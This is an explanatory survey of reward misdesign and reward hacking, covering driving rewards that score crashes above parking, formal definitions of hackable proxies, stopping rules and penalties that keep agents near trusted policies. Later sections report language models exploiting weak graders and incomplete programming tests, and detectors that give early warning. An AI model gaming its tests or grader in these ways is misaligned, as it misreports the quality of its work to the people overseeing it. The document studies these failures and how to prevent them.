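Other researchers have tried to make the rules exact. *Regulation-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Autonomous Racing* (2025) considers races between two cars. The car behind gains the right of way once it is close enough along the track and far enough to one side. The driver in front must then leave room on that side, if there was room when the other car gained the right of way. The overtaking car is responsible for avoiding a collision throughout the manoeuvre. *Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (2025) builds rules of sportsmanship into the program that plans a car's moves, and argues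 that research on autonomous racing has largely neglected such rules.

A computer can check the right-of-way rules from distances alone, so the rules could give an agent the clear signal that GT Sophy's designers lacked. But they leave out much of what stewards consider, such as whether the contact ruined the other driver's race, and the paper calls them a simplified abstraction. An agent trained to maximise a reward based on these rules could find collisions they don't cover, as GT Sophy did with its hand-written rules.

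Sportsmanship is hard to measure for the same reason it is hard to reward. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* reports that human experts typically judge the agents meant for the released game. The paper's own experiments use the total time an agent spends touching other cars, which counts against the agent even when another car runs into it.

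## Published driving rewards that prefer crashing

Hardly anyone would dispute that a car is better off parked than driving to a certain crash. W. Bradley Knox and four colleagues used this judgment to test published reward functions for self-driving cars. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, they report that seven of the nine reward functions they could test scored the crash higher than staying parked.

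"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" reviews 19 papers. They include every paper on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving that the researchers could find at a leading robotics or machine-learning venue, and some from respected venues that specialise in driving. The researchers picked ten arbitrarily to study in depth. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a drive, so the researchers wrote to the other nine papers' authors for the missing details.

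They then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | What counts as a failure | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for behaviour that designers expect to help, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | A penalty for changing lanes discourages moving away from an erratic driver |
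| Preference order | One drive scores above another that people agree is better | A crash scores above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people would | Crashing every few hundred metres scores above not driving |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents repeat an unwanted behaviour that earns reward | A car circles to collect the same progress again |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no term | Passenger comfort |
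| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both cover damage to the car |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until their agent performs well | Hand-tuned weights that suit one learning algorithm |
| Incomplete description | A paper leaves out part of the problem | No discount factor or time step |

### A crash against a parked car

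The test of preference order starts with two drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. People agree that staying parked is better. The next step is to add up the rewards that each drive would earn under the published formula. If the crash has the higher return, the reward function ranks at least this pair wrongly.

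The 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, has a reward that can be higher for crashing than for staying parked. It gives 1 point per metre towards the goal and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 points if the car ends up entirely in the opposite lane, and only 0.00002 points for total collision damage. On a 1-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes at the halfway mark in the wrong lane scores 500 + 3 − 2 = 501 points, while a parked car scores 0.

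The table gives the returns for five of the nine rewards.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Reach the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, town route | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CARLA, roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| CARLA, route with a target speed | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Crossing a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving among pedestrians | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

(The audit prints −515.71 for the crash among pedestrians, but its own formula and its later results give the figure shown here.)

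Only the last two rewards in the table give the parked car a higher score than the crash. In the target-speed task, much of the problem is how the reward treats standing still. The parked car loses points at every step for missing its target speed, and it loses 50 points if it runs out of time, the same as for a collision.

The seven failures include the rally reward of Jaritz and colleagues, though Knox's team says it should not be judged by real-world safety standards. The comparison excludes the tenth paper because its simulated cars apparently could not collide.

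These sums leave out discounting, which the audit treats as part of the training method rather than the task. Discounting would not fix a reward like the first one in the table, because the points for progress come before the crash penalty and so lose less of their value than the penalty does.

### How much crashing a reward accepts

A reward can rank outcomes correctly and still favor dangerous driving. Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives the example of a reward that assigns 10 points to a successful drive, 0 to staying parked and −50 to a crash. A car that succeeds on 90% of its trips and crashes on the rest averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so it scores higher than the parked car, though few people would ride in it.

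The indifference point is the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. Let $p$ be the share of drives that succeed, and let $G$ be the return of each outcome. Then

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

The junction task has simple numbers. Its reward subtracts 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision, and it adds 1 point for reaching the other side. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds and earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 points. A car that crashes after 2 seconds gets −10.1, and one that waits until the 20-second limit gets −1. This gives

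$$p = \frac{-1 - (-10.1)}{0.8 - (-10.1)} = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.835$$

Crossing therefore scores better than waiting if fewer than about one attempt in six ends in a crash. To convert this rate into distance, Knox and his co-authors count about 5.1 (that is, $p/(1-p)$) successful crossings for every crash and add half a crossing for the failed attempt. At about 20 metres per crossing, the indifference point is one collision every 0.11 kilometres. The pedestrian reward is the strictest of the nine, at one collision every 1.02 kilometres.

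US law gives rough bounds on the crash risk people accept, since it lets sober 16-year-olds drive but not drunk ones. According to the audit, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 would be acceptable even under the pedestrian reward. This implies that the drunk teenager has roughly one collision every 2,000 kilometres. The audit assumes that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37, so a sober teenager would have about one every 75,000 kilometres.

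The human figures count only collisions reported to the police, so real drivers hit things more often than the figures show. Measuring by distance also makes the junction reward look worse, because people drive most of their kilometres between junctions. If a driver met one such junction per kilometre, the reward would allow a collision about every 6 kilometres, which is still more than 300 times the drunk teenager's rate.

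### A flat crash penalty in a racing game

Suppose a racing game gives 1 point per metre and subtracts a flat 500 points for a crash, which ends the run. A car that crashes after 2,000 metres scores 2,000 − 500 = 1,500 points, while a car that never starts scores 0, so the crash also scores higher than standing still under this reward.

With a penalty of 2,500 points, the same crash scores −500. If a full lap is 4,000 metres, the indifference point is $p$ = 500/4,500, or about 0.11, which means one crash every 2.5 kilometres. This distance in metres equals the penalty in points because the car earns 1 point per metre. A reward of this kind would therefore need a penalty of about 2 million points to be as strict as the drunk teenager's record.

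Many training programs clip each reward to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, to keep learning stable, and this can shrink a large collision penalty. Knox gives the example of a reward function that assigns −1,000,000 to a collision and 1 to arriving. After clipping to that range, the collision penalty would be −1, the same size as the reward for arriving.

The audit also suggests expressing every outcome in money as a principled way to choose the size of the penalty. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Prices for comfort, delay and obeying the law are harder to find.

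A parked car may be the wrong comparison for a racing game, though, because it cannot win, and a racing team might well prefer a driver who crashes while trying. Comparing a crash with a slow, clean lap is more useful. With the original 500-point penalty, the clean lap earns 4,000 points and the crash earns 1,500, so the reward ranks them correctly. Which comparisons matter depends on the choices the agent will have.

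### Hints and trial and error

Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used reward shaping, for example by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of its lane or for overtaking. The audit studied eight of these papers in depth, and none separated the shaping rewards from the true reward or mentioned a guarantee like the one for potential-based rewards. Knox's team recommends that designers reward outcomes and let the agent work out how to achieve them.

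Genuine goals can also conflict, as when saving fuel discourages a driver from accelerating out of danger. But if the designers weight both goals correctly, the trade-off that scores best is the one they want. When a reward is only a hint about how to drive well, an agent can gain points while its driving gets worse.

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained Roach, an earlier CARLA agent rewarded for matching a target speed set by hand-written rules. At a red light the target speed is zero, so a stationary car receives the full speed reward. Some agents learned to stay stopped through the short green phase and wait for the next red. Many later stopped doing this, but the finished agents still slowed down as they approached green lights.

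All eight research groups that told Knox's team how they had designed their rewards had used trial and error. Each group trained an agent, watched it drive, and changed the reward's terms or weights until it drove acceptably. This removes faults that show up in training, which may be why the audit found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. But a crash penalty that is far too small can go unnoticed if the simulated car has learned to avoid most crashes for other reasons.

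Designers may also end up with a reward that suits only the algorithm and training time they used for tuning. Any later comparison with other algorithms then favours the one used for tuning.

According to the audit, trial and error is acceptable in two cases. Designers can use it to tune a shaping reward that they keep separate from the true one, and they can correct the true reward when they learn something about what they want by watching an agent's behaviour. Fuchs and colleagues found their wall penalty by trial and error, but they measured the result separately, by lap time.

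### What experts do when they write rewards

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied the habit directly. It shares three authors with the audit, so the two studies are not independent. In a survey of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% said they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function.

The researchers tested for overfitting in a small grid world where an agent has to eat as often as possible but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. They generated 5,196 reward functions from a fixed set of numbers, trained agents on them, and ranked the rewards by how often the agents ate. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. To compare learning algorithms, the researchers used a separate set of 107 rewards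 written by human experts. The rankings of these rewards also differed greatly between algorithms, with correlations no higher than 0.25.

Jaeger and colleagues saw something similar in CARLA. When they updated the agent from small batches of experience, it scored 34 points on the benchmark with Roach's shaped reward and 21 with their simpler one. With batches four times as large, it scored 2 with Roach's reward and 38 with the simpler one.

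Booth and colleagues' study included 30 human experts from four US universities, mostly PhD students. Each had an hour to train an agent for the grid world, and wrote a reward by choosing a number for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise would have worked with every available algorithm. But 97% added hints, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least some layouts of the grid.

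Most participants (83%) judged how good each situation was on its own, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and negative numbers for the rest. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible.

The driving rewards contain the same mistake. In the roundabout task, a collision subtracts 10 points, but the car collects a speed reward of up to 5 points ten times a second, so it can recover the loss in about a fifth of a second.

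Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants overfitted their rewards. They counted anyone who had tried and discarded a reward that did much better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition is broad, because a participant tuning for one algorithm had little reason to check the others. They advise defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help the agent learn.

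### Driving rewards since the audit

Newer papers still use the kinds of terms the audit criticised. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives credit for distance and speed, penalises deviation from the lane's centre and subtracts a fixed amount for a crash. The weights determine whether a crash scores higher than parking. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists many other terms, including a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a parked car would also receive.

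*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) instead scores driving in 3.2-second blocks and replaces a block's entire return with −5 if the car collides, so progress within the block can't offset the crash. Progress from earlier blocks presumably still counts, so a long drive that ends in a crash could still score higher than staying parked.

Researchers have also automated the ranking test. In *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024), Sun, Liu and colleagues check whether a new reward scores recorded successes above recorded failures before training on it. They compare the average reward per step because successful attempts often end sooner and so have less time to collect points. However, their check would miss the audit's main finding because a crashed car and a parked car have both failed to arrive, so it would never compare the two. *Towards Improving Reward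 Design in RL* (2025) proposes a broader score for how far a reward agrees with a person's rankings.

### Whether a training reward has to rank every drive correctly

A designer can reply that a training reward only has to produce a good driver, so it doesn't matter how it ranks drives the finished car will never make. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) traces the distinction to a 2009 paper by Satinder Singh and colleagues, who separated the reward an agent maximises from the "fitness" by which its designer judges the result. In the 2026 paper's tests on simulated robots, how closely a machine-written reward matched the benchmark's own reward had almost no correlation with the trained robot's score.

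Jaeger and colleagues' simple reward supports the reply. It gives 1 point for each per cent of the route completed, reduced for minor violations such as speeding. A collision subtracts 1 point and ends the drive. A car that crashes halfway gets 49 points and a parked car gets 0, so the reward fails the audit's test. Yet their final agent, which had far more training data than Roach, scored 64 on the benchmark to Roach's 22. The agent is deterred from crashing because it would lose the points for the rest of the route, and a clean drive earns 100. The researchers kept the collision penalty small so that an agent that could not yet drive would not lose points for setting off.

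Knox and his co-authors anticipated this argument and answer that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. The final reward would then rank crashes properly without having discouraged the agent from driving early in training.

Designers sometimes want some simulated cars to drive badly. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) give each car 0.25 points per waypoint and draw its collision penalty at random, so that the roads contain a variety of drivers. A reward that ranked every crash below parking would defeat that purpose. At 10 metres per second, even the most heavily penalised car loses only 2 points in a collision, the value of eight waypoints.

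Jaeger and colleagues point out that the best possible drive under their reward is also the best under the benchmark. This is a weaker defence of the reward for real agents, which fall short of that drive. A policy that finishes 98% of its trips and crashes halfway on the rest averages 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 49, or about 99 points. A policy that never crashes but always stops 2% short of its destination gets 98, so the reward favours the one that crashes.

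The reply also requires a trustworthy measure of how well the trained driver performs. The CARLA benchmark multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with each infraction, so a car that crashes halfway still scores more than a parked one. A better training reward can't correct this flaw in the benchmark. In the robot tests, an agent trained to scratch a patient's itch did well on its benchmark even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

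Finally, the car has to stay in conditions like those it trained in. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what its designers want, interpreted in light of the situations they had in mind. A reward that works on dry simulated roads may never have been used to choose between driving and staying at home. People face that choice in severe weather, and some decide not to drive. An agent that keeps learning or planning with a reward that ranks a halfway crash above parking will set out in any weather as long as it expects to get halfway.

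## Whether stronger agents exploit a flawed reward more

Jaeger and colleagues trained a good driver with a reward that ranks driving halfway and then crashing above staying parked. But a more capable agent might exploit a flaw that a weaker one would not. Pan and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training agents of different ability on the same flawed rewards.

### A car held on the on-ramp

In one traffic simulation, cars join a highway from an on-ramp. A model of human driving controls most of the cars, and the trained policy controls the acceleration of the rest. The intended objective is a short average commute, but the proxy reward is average speed. Policies with small neural networks merged their car onto the highway, but those with larger networks stopped it on the ramp so the more numerous cars on the highway did not have to slow down.

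Suppose 20 cars are on the highway at 30 metres per second and one more is waiting on the ramp to merge. If it merges and everyone slows to 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If it stays stopped, the average is (20 × 30 + 0)/21, or about 28.6, so the policy earns more reward by keeping it on the ramp.

Now suppose each car has 1.5 kilometres to go. If the car merges, all 21 journeys take 60 seconds. If it waits, the other 20 drivers each save 10 seconds, or 200 seconds in total. Once the waiting driver's journey takes longer than 260 seconds, the average commute is worse than it would have been with the merge. For $n$ cars that each travel a distance $d$ at speed $v_i$, the two measures are

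$$\text{average speed} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \qquad\qquad \text{average commute} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d}{v_i}$$

A stopped car adds nothing to the first sum, no matter how long it stays stopped, but a car's term in the second sum grows without limit as its speed approaches zero.

### Nine proxies in four environments

Pan and colleagues also trained agents to set lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and play the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards for the four environments. The insulin proxy, for example, put the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health.

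The researchers varied the agents' ability in four ways: the size of the neural network, the length of training, how finely the agent could adjust its actions, and how accurately it observed its surroundings. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. Five of the nine proxies led to reward hacking, and in four of those cases the agents' behaviour changed abruptly at some level of ability, which the researchers called a phase transition. This happened on the ramp, where cars controlled by the smaller networks merged normally, so a designer who tested only those networks would have missed the change.

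The researchers made every proxy flawed on purpose, so five out of nine doesn't estimate how often real rewards fail. The other four show that an agent can train on a flawed reward without hacking it. The networks were also tiny compared with today's language models, so the study couldn't show whether the pattern would continue at much larger sizes.

### When a proxy is hackable

Later in 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of the risk. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$. A proxy is hackable if the agent can switch from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ such that

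$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

Suppose a racing car can take a bend in three ways, with invented values for the true objective and two possible proxies.

| Policy | True value | Progress reward | Coarse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake and take a clean line | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Creep round slowly | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Grind along the wall | 1 | 9 | 3 |

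The progress reward is hackable, because an agent that switches from braking to grinding gains 1 point of proxy reward and loses 9 points of true value. The coarse reward wrongly gives creeping and grinding the same score, but it never scores a worse policy above a better one, so it is unhackable if these three policies are the only ones available.

The coarse reward becomes hackable if the agent can choose at random. Suppose it brakes with probability 0.2 and otherwise grinds. Its true value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, and its coarse reward is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4. An agent that switches from creeping to this mixture raises its coarse reward from 3 to 4.4 while its true value falls from 4 to 2.8.

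Skalse and his co-authors prove that in every environment with finitely many states and actions, only two kinds of proxy are unhackable if the agent may use any stochastic policy (one that chooses actions at random with set probabilities). One kind ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The other gives every policy the same value, so the agent can't learn anything from it.

The proof is short for agents that can pick a policy at random at the start and stick to it. Take two non-constant rewards that are unhackable with respect to each other. They share a best policy and a worst policy. Under each reward, any other policy has the same value as some mixture of these two. Suppose a policy matches a mixture with 60% of the best policy under the true reward, but only 40% under the proxy. A 50% mixture then beats that policy under the proxy and loses to it under the true reward, which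 contradicts unhackability. The two percentages must therefore agree for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

The same conclusion holds for agents that make a fresh random choice at every step, but the proof is different. A policy's expected return is each reward multiplied by how often the policy collects it, added up:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

$F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. An agent can shift these visit counts in any direction the environment allows by slightly adjusting its action probabilities. Unless the two rewards increase in exactly the same directions, some small shift raises one and lowers the other. Such shifts remain possible even among only the policies that score nearly the best on the proxy, or only those that are almost deterministic.

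The theorem does not apply to a finite list of policies, such as the deterministic policies of a finite environment, because the agent cannot move gradually from one policy to the next. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen, but a reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

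They also prove that, for any finite list of policies in which at least two have different visit counts, every reward forms an unhackable pair with some other reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition: the visit counts must not all lie on one line. Two policies are therefore not enough, since a proxy can only match their true order, reverse it or rank them equally.

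These results concern what could go wrong, and Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, because a proxy counts as hackable even if training would never encounter the pair of policies it misranks. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under a repaired proxy, and proves that the repaired proxy is unhackable on that pair. That may be enough for a designer who only has to choose between the old policy and the new one.

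### How often more training makes things worse

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimising a proxy lowers the true reward. They generated many small artificial decision problems, such as grids, cliffs and randomly connected states, and gave each one a random true reward and ten proxies that differed from it by varying amounts. They then optimised the proxies with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return reached a peak and then fell.

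This figure depends on how the researchers sampled the rewards. Designers don't choose proxies at random, so real proxies could fail either more often or less often.

The researchers explain the fall with geometry. If visit counts serve as coordinates, each policy is a point, and together the policies fill a solid with flat faces. The proxy is a direction in this space, and training moves the policy along it. At first this also raises the true reward, as long as the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it slides along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. The policy turns again at each further face, and the true reward may start to fall at any of these turns. With every turn, the policy gains less proxy reward per unit of distance.

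That shrinking gain tells a designer when to stop. Suppose the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. If training moves at an angle φ to the proxy, the proxy rises at cos φ times its steepest possible rate. In the worst case, the true reward lies on the other side of the proxy, at an angle of φ + θ to the direction of training. It starts to fall when φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as

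$$\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$$

With θ = 30 degrees, the designer should stop when the proxy is rising at less than half its steepest possible rate.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that this rule prevents any fall in the true reward, provided θ is an upper limit on the angle. If the proxy reward also rises more and more slowly during training, as their geometry suggests it should, the rule picks the stopping point with the best worst-case result. But if the designer's estimate of θ is too small, the true reward can fall as far as it would have without the rule. The designer must also estimate visit counts, which takes a lot of computation in large environments.

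In the tests, the rule prevented every fall but gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. About four fifths of the original runs had no fall. The rule therefore makes sense mainly where a fall would be very harmful.

Racing designers have an easier option, because they can measure lap times during training and keep the fastest version of the agent. Karwowski and colleagues also found that the falls in true reward were milder in agents with low discount factors. The wall-scraping cars seem to conflict with this finding, since their low discount factor may have caused the problem, but the two cases measure success differently. Karwowski and colleagues discount the true reward and the proxy equally, whereas a lap time counts every second in full.

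Using a signal to decide when to stop training can lose much less performance when the signal follows the true objective closely. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests such a signal on language models of three sizes, trained to answer medical questions against a weak automatic grader. The signal correlated at 0.96 or higher with the scores of a panel of reference judges. Stopping where it peaked lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score. Choosing the version that the weak grader scored highest lost between 0.45% and 1.81%, so the signal prevented only a small loss.

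### Staying near a trusted policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note that designers usually choose a proxy that rises and falls with the true objective under the ordinary behaviour they have in mind. Among human drivers, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. Human drivers so rarely wait on the ramp forever that the designer never considers the possibility.

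They therefore define reward hacking relative to a base policy that the designers already trust, such as a model of human driving. A proxy is reasonable if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when an agent that optimises the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. By this definition, a proxy can misrank many policies and still be safe to use.

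Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the true improvement. Let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be the new policy's gains over the base policy, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The term χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. It grows quickly when the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely does.

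If the correlation r is 0.8, then √(1 − r²) = 0.6. When the proxy rises by 1 standard deviation at a χ² of 1, the true reward improves by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If the agent needs a χ² of 4 for the same proxy gain, the lower bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

The guarantee holds only if the new policy never does anything the base policy would never do. It doesn't ensure an improvement, because there may be no policy for which the limit is above zero. But an agent that maximises the limit can always fall back on the base policy, for which the limit is zero.

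Developers of language models already penalise a model for diverging from the original model, usually by comparing the probabilities the two give to its responses. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that in longer tasks, designers should also compare the situations the policies reach. In the insulin simulation, a policy can act much like the base policy, giving only slightly less insulin at every step, and still let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

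They tested both kinds of penalty in three of Pan and colleagues' environments. The table gives the median true reward, where values closer to zero are better.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2,280 | −12.26 | −72,600 |
| Proxy alone | −57,380 | −29.57 | −599,000 |
| Proxy, with a standard penalty on unusual actions | −1,330 | −12.20 | −73,400 |
| Proxy, with a χ² penalty on unusual states and actions | −1,150 | −11.17 | −47,600 |
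| True reward | −930 | −2.65 | −43,400 |

Optimising the proxy alone was disastrous in the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks. With the χ² penalty, the agents beat the base policy in all three. They closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. A good pandemic policy may be very different from the base policy, in which case the penalty rules it out along with the bad ones.

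The results also somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice. For each penalty, the researchers report the strength that gave the most true reward, but a designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way. The designer could use the theorem to calculate a suggested strength, but only if they knew the correlation. However, the χ² penalty on states and actions worked across a fairly wide range of strengths.

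In Gran Turismo, the base policy could be a careful human driver, who almost never grinds along a wall, so the penalty would discourage the agent from doing that. But it would also discourage other driving unlike a human's, and Fuchs and colleagues' agent beat every human on record partly by taking a line that an expert said he could not follow safely.

A strong penalty for straying from the starting model can also do more harm than good. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories that a second model judged. A larger model that took no part in the training then rated the stories on a scale like the one used for chess players. The best version scored about 380 points with the strongest penalty and more than 1,100 with the weakest. Stories from the weakly penalized model might still have deteriorated in a longer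 run.

How far it is safe to stray also depends on how good the proxy is. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates performance to the amount of human-style preference data used to train a proxy, with a formula that explains 97% to 99% of the variation in the paper's tests.

### Results from larger models

The evidence since Pan and colleagues' study is mixed, although the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* states that the risks of reward hacking "scale directly with model capabilities". In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) sorts published findings by whether problems grow or shrink with model size, and lists reward hacking under both. Pan and colleagues' study is listed under growth. A result listed under shrinkage is that a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised its proxy less than one with 1 billion.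 Most of the comparisons Canale lists cover only two to five model sizes, too few to establish a trend with much confidence.

Raychev and colleagues found both patterns in one project. They trained story-writing models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against two kinds of judge. When the judge gave its verdict directly, larger writers earned better ratings from the independent model. When the judge reasoned before its verdict, the largest writer's ratings reached the highest peak but began to decline after about 130 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter writer's ratings peaked at around step 320, and those of the two smallest peaked near the end of the run. The researchers suggest that larger writers may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they did not test this.

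A larger model can hack less under the same reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models that answer safety questions about images. With the better of two rewards, the rate of hacking fell from 25.5% at 2 billion parameters to 11.9% at 32 billion. With the cruder reward, even the largest model gave a worse answer than the model it started from in 54.9% of comparisons.

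In the medical question-answering study, models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all exploited the weak grader and reached similar scores with it. The reference judges still scored the larger models higher, so a larger model can be more useful than a smaller one even when both exploit their grader.

Programming tests offer similar evidence, although it is harder to interpret. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write 30 programs, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not a second set that checked whether the features worked together. Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. Even the strongest models had a gap between the two scores. The worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold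 increase in program length, and letting the agents work longer did not reliably close them.

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking. But a weak model may produce the same gap without taking a deliberate shortcut, if it tries to write a database and gets each feature working but fails to connect them. Their result clearly shows that visible tests overstate the quality of weaker models' work, but it is less convincing evidence that those models are more prone to exploit the tests.

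### Which behaviour scores highest

A more capable agent is better at finding exploits, but it is also better at the intended task. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the intended behaviour can score as well as the exploit.

In the highway task, waiting on the ramp scores more than merging, however well the car drives. A better optimiser is more likely to find this strategy, and greater driving skill doesn't remove the incentive to use it. In the programming tasks, however, a correct program passes every visible test, so a model that can write one gains nothing from a shortcut. Similarly, GT Sophy's racing etiquette improved as it became more competent, because a clean pass earned more than the same pass with a collision.

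The cars that scraped along the wall could belong in either group. If scraping the wall earned more reward than the best clean line, as it does in the invented bend with a discount factor of 0.98, better drivers would still have done it. If the agents did it only because they had not yet learned to take the bend cleanly, more training might have been enough to stop it.

An agent can also exploit a flawed reward because the intended task is too hard for it. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming contest problems, using an incomplete set of tests that it could fool. The model's score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 out of 1 after about 100 training steps and then collapsed to 0.12, while its score on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86. Correct programs would have passed the incomplete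 tests too, but an exploit earned the reward even on problems the model couldn't solve, so it was more dependable. A stronger model would have needed the exploit less, but might also have discovered it earlier.

### Warning signs before a sudden change

Abrupt changes are hard to monitor because they are hard to predict from the agent's past behaviour. Pan and colleagues proposed automatic detectors that flag unusual behaviour by comparing a new policy with a trusted one, and they tested several simple versions. These detectors can react only after the policy has started to act differently.

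Beigi and colleagues looked for early signs that a model would hack its tests. At intervals during training, they showed the model a finished program and asked whether the program was correct, whether it would pass the tests, and how the tests could be exploited. Two other models graded the answers. The model first became better at judging correctness, then at predicting whether programs would pass, and then at explaining exploits, all before it hacked the tests regularly. Versions that scored high on these questions but showed little visible hacking tended to hack often later.

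*SimHack* (2026) predicts, before a training run starts, when detectable hacking will begin. The method learns from reference runs and also works for runs that differ in model size, learning rate, prompt order or number of attempts per prompt. The paper recommends it mainly for comparing the risk of different training set-ups, because it does not reproduce every detail of a full run. It is probably least useful for exploits that nobody has seen yet, because it depends on reference runs.

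## Racing rewards written by language models or learned from judgements

People wrote most of the rewards in the earlier cases by hand and corrected them after an agent exposed a fault. This process is slow. Sony AI describes GT Sophy's eight-part reward as the product of years of iterative design. Researchers have tried to speed up the process by having a program infer the reward from people's judgements of behaviour, or by having a language model write the reward from an instruction in plain English.

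### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players without giving them the task's own reward. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. The researchers fitted a neural network, called a reward model, to these choices and trained the agent to maximise the reward that the model predicted. People kept judging new clips as the agent's behaviour changed.

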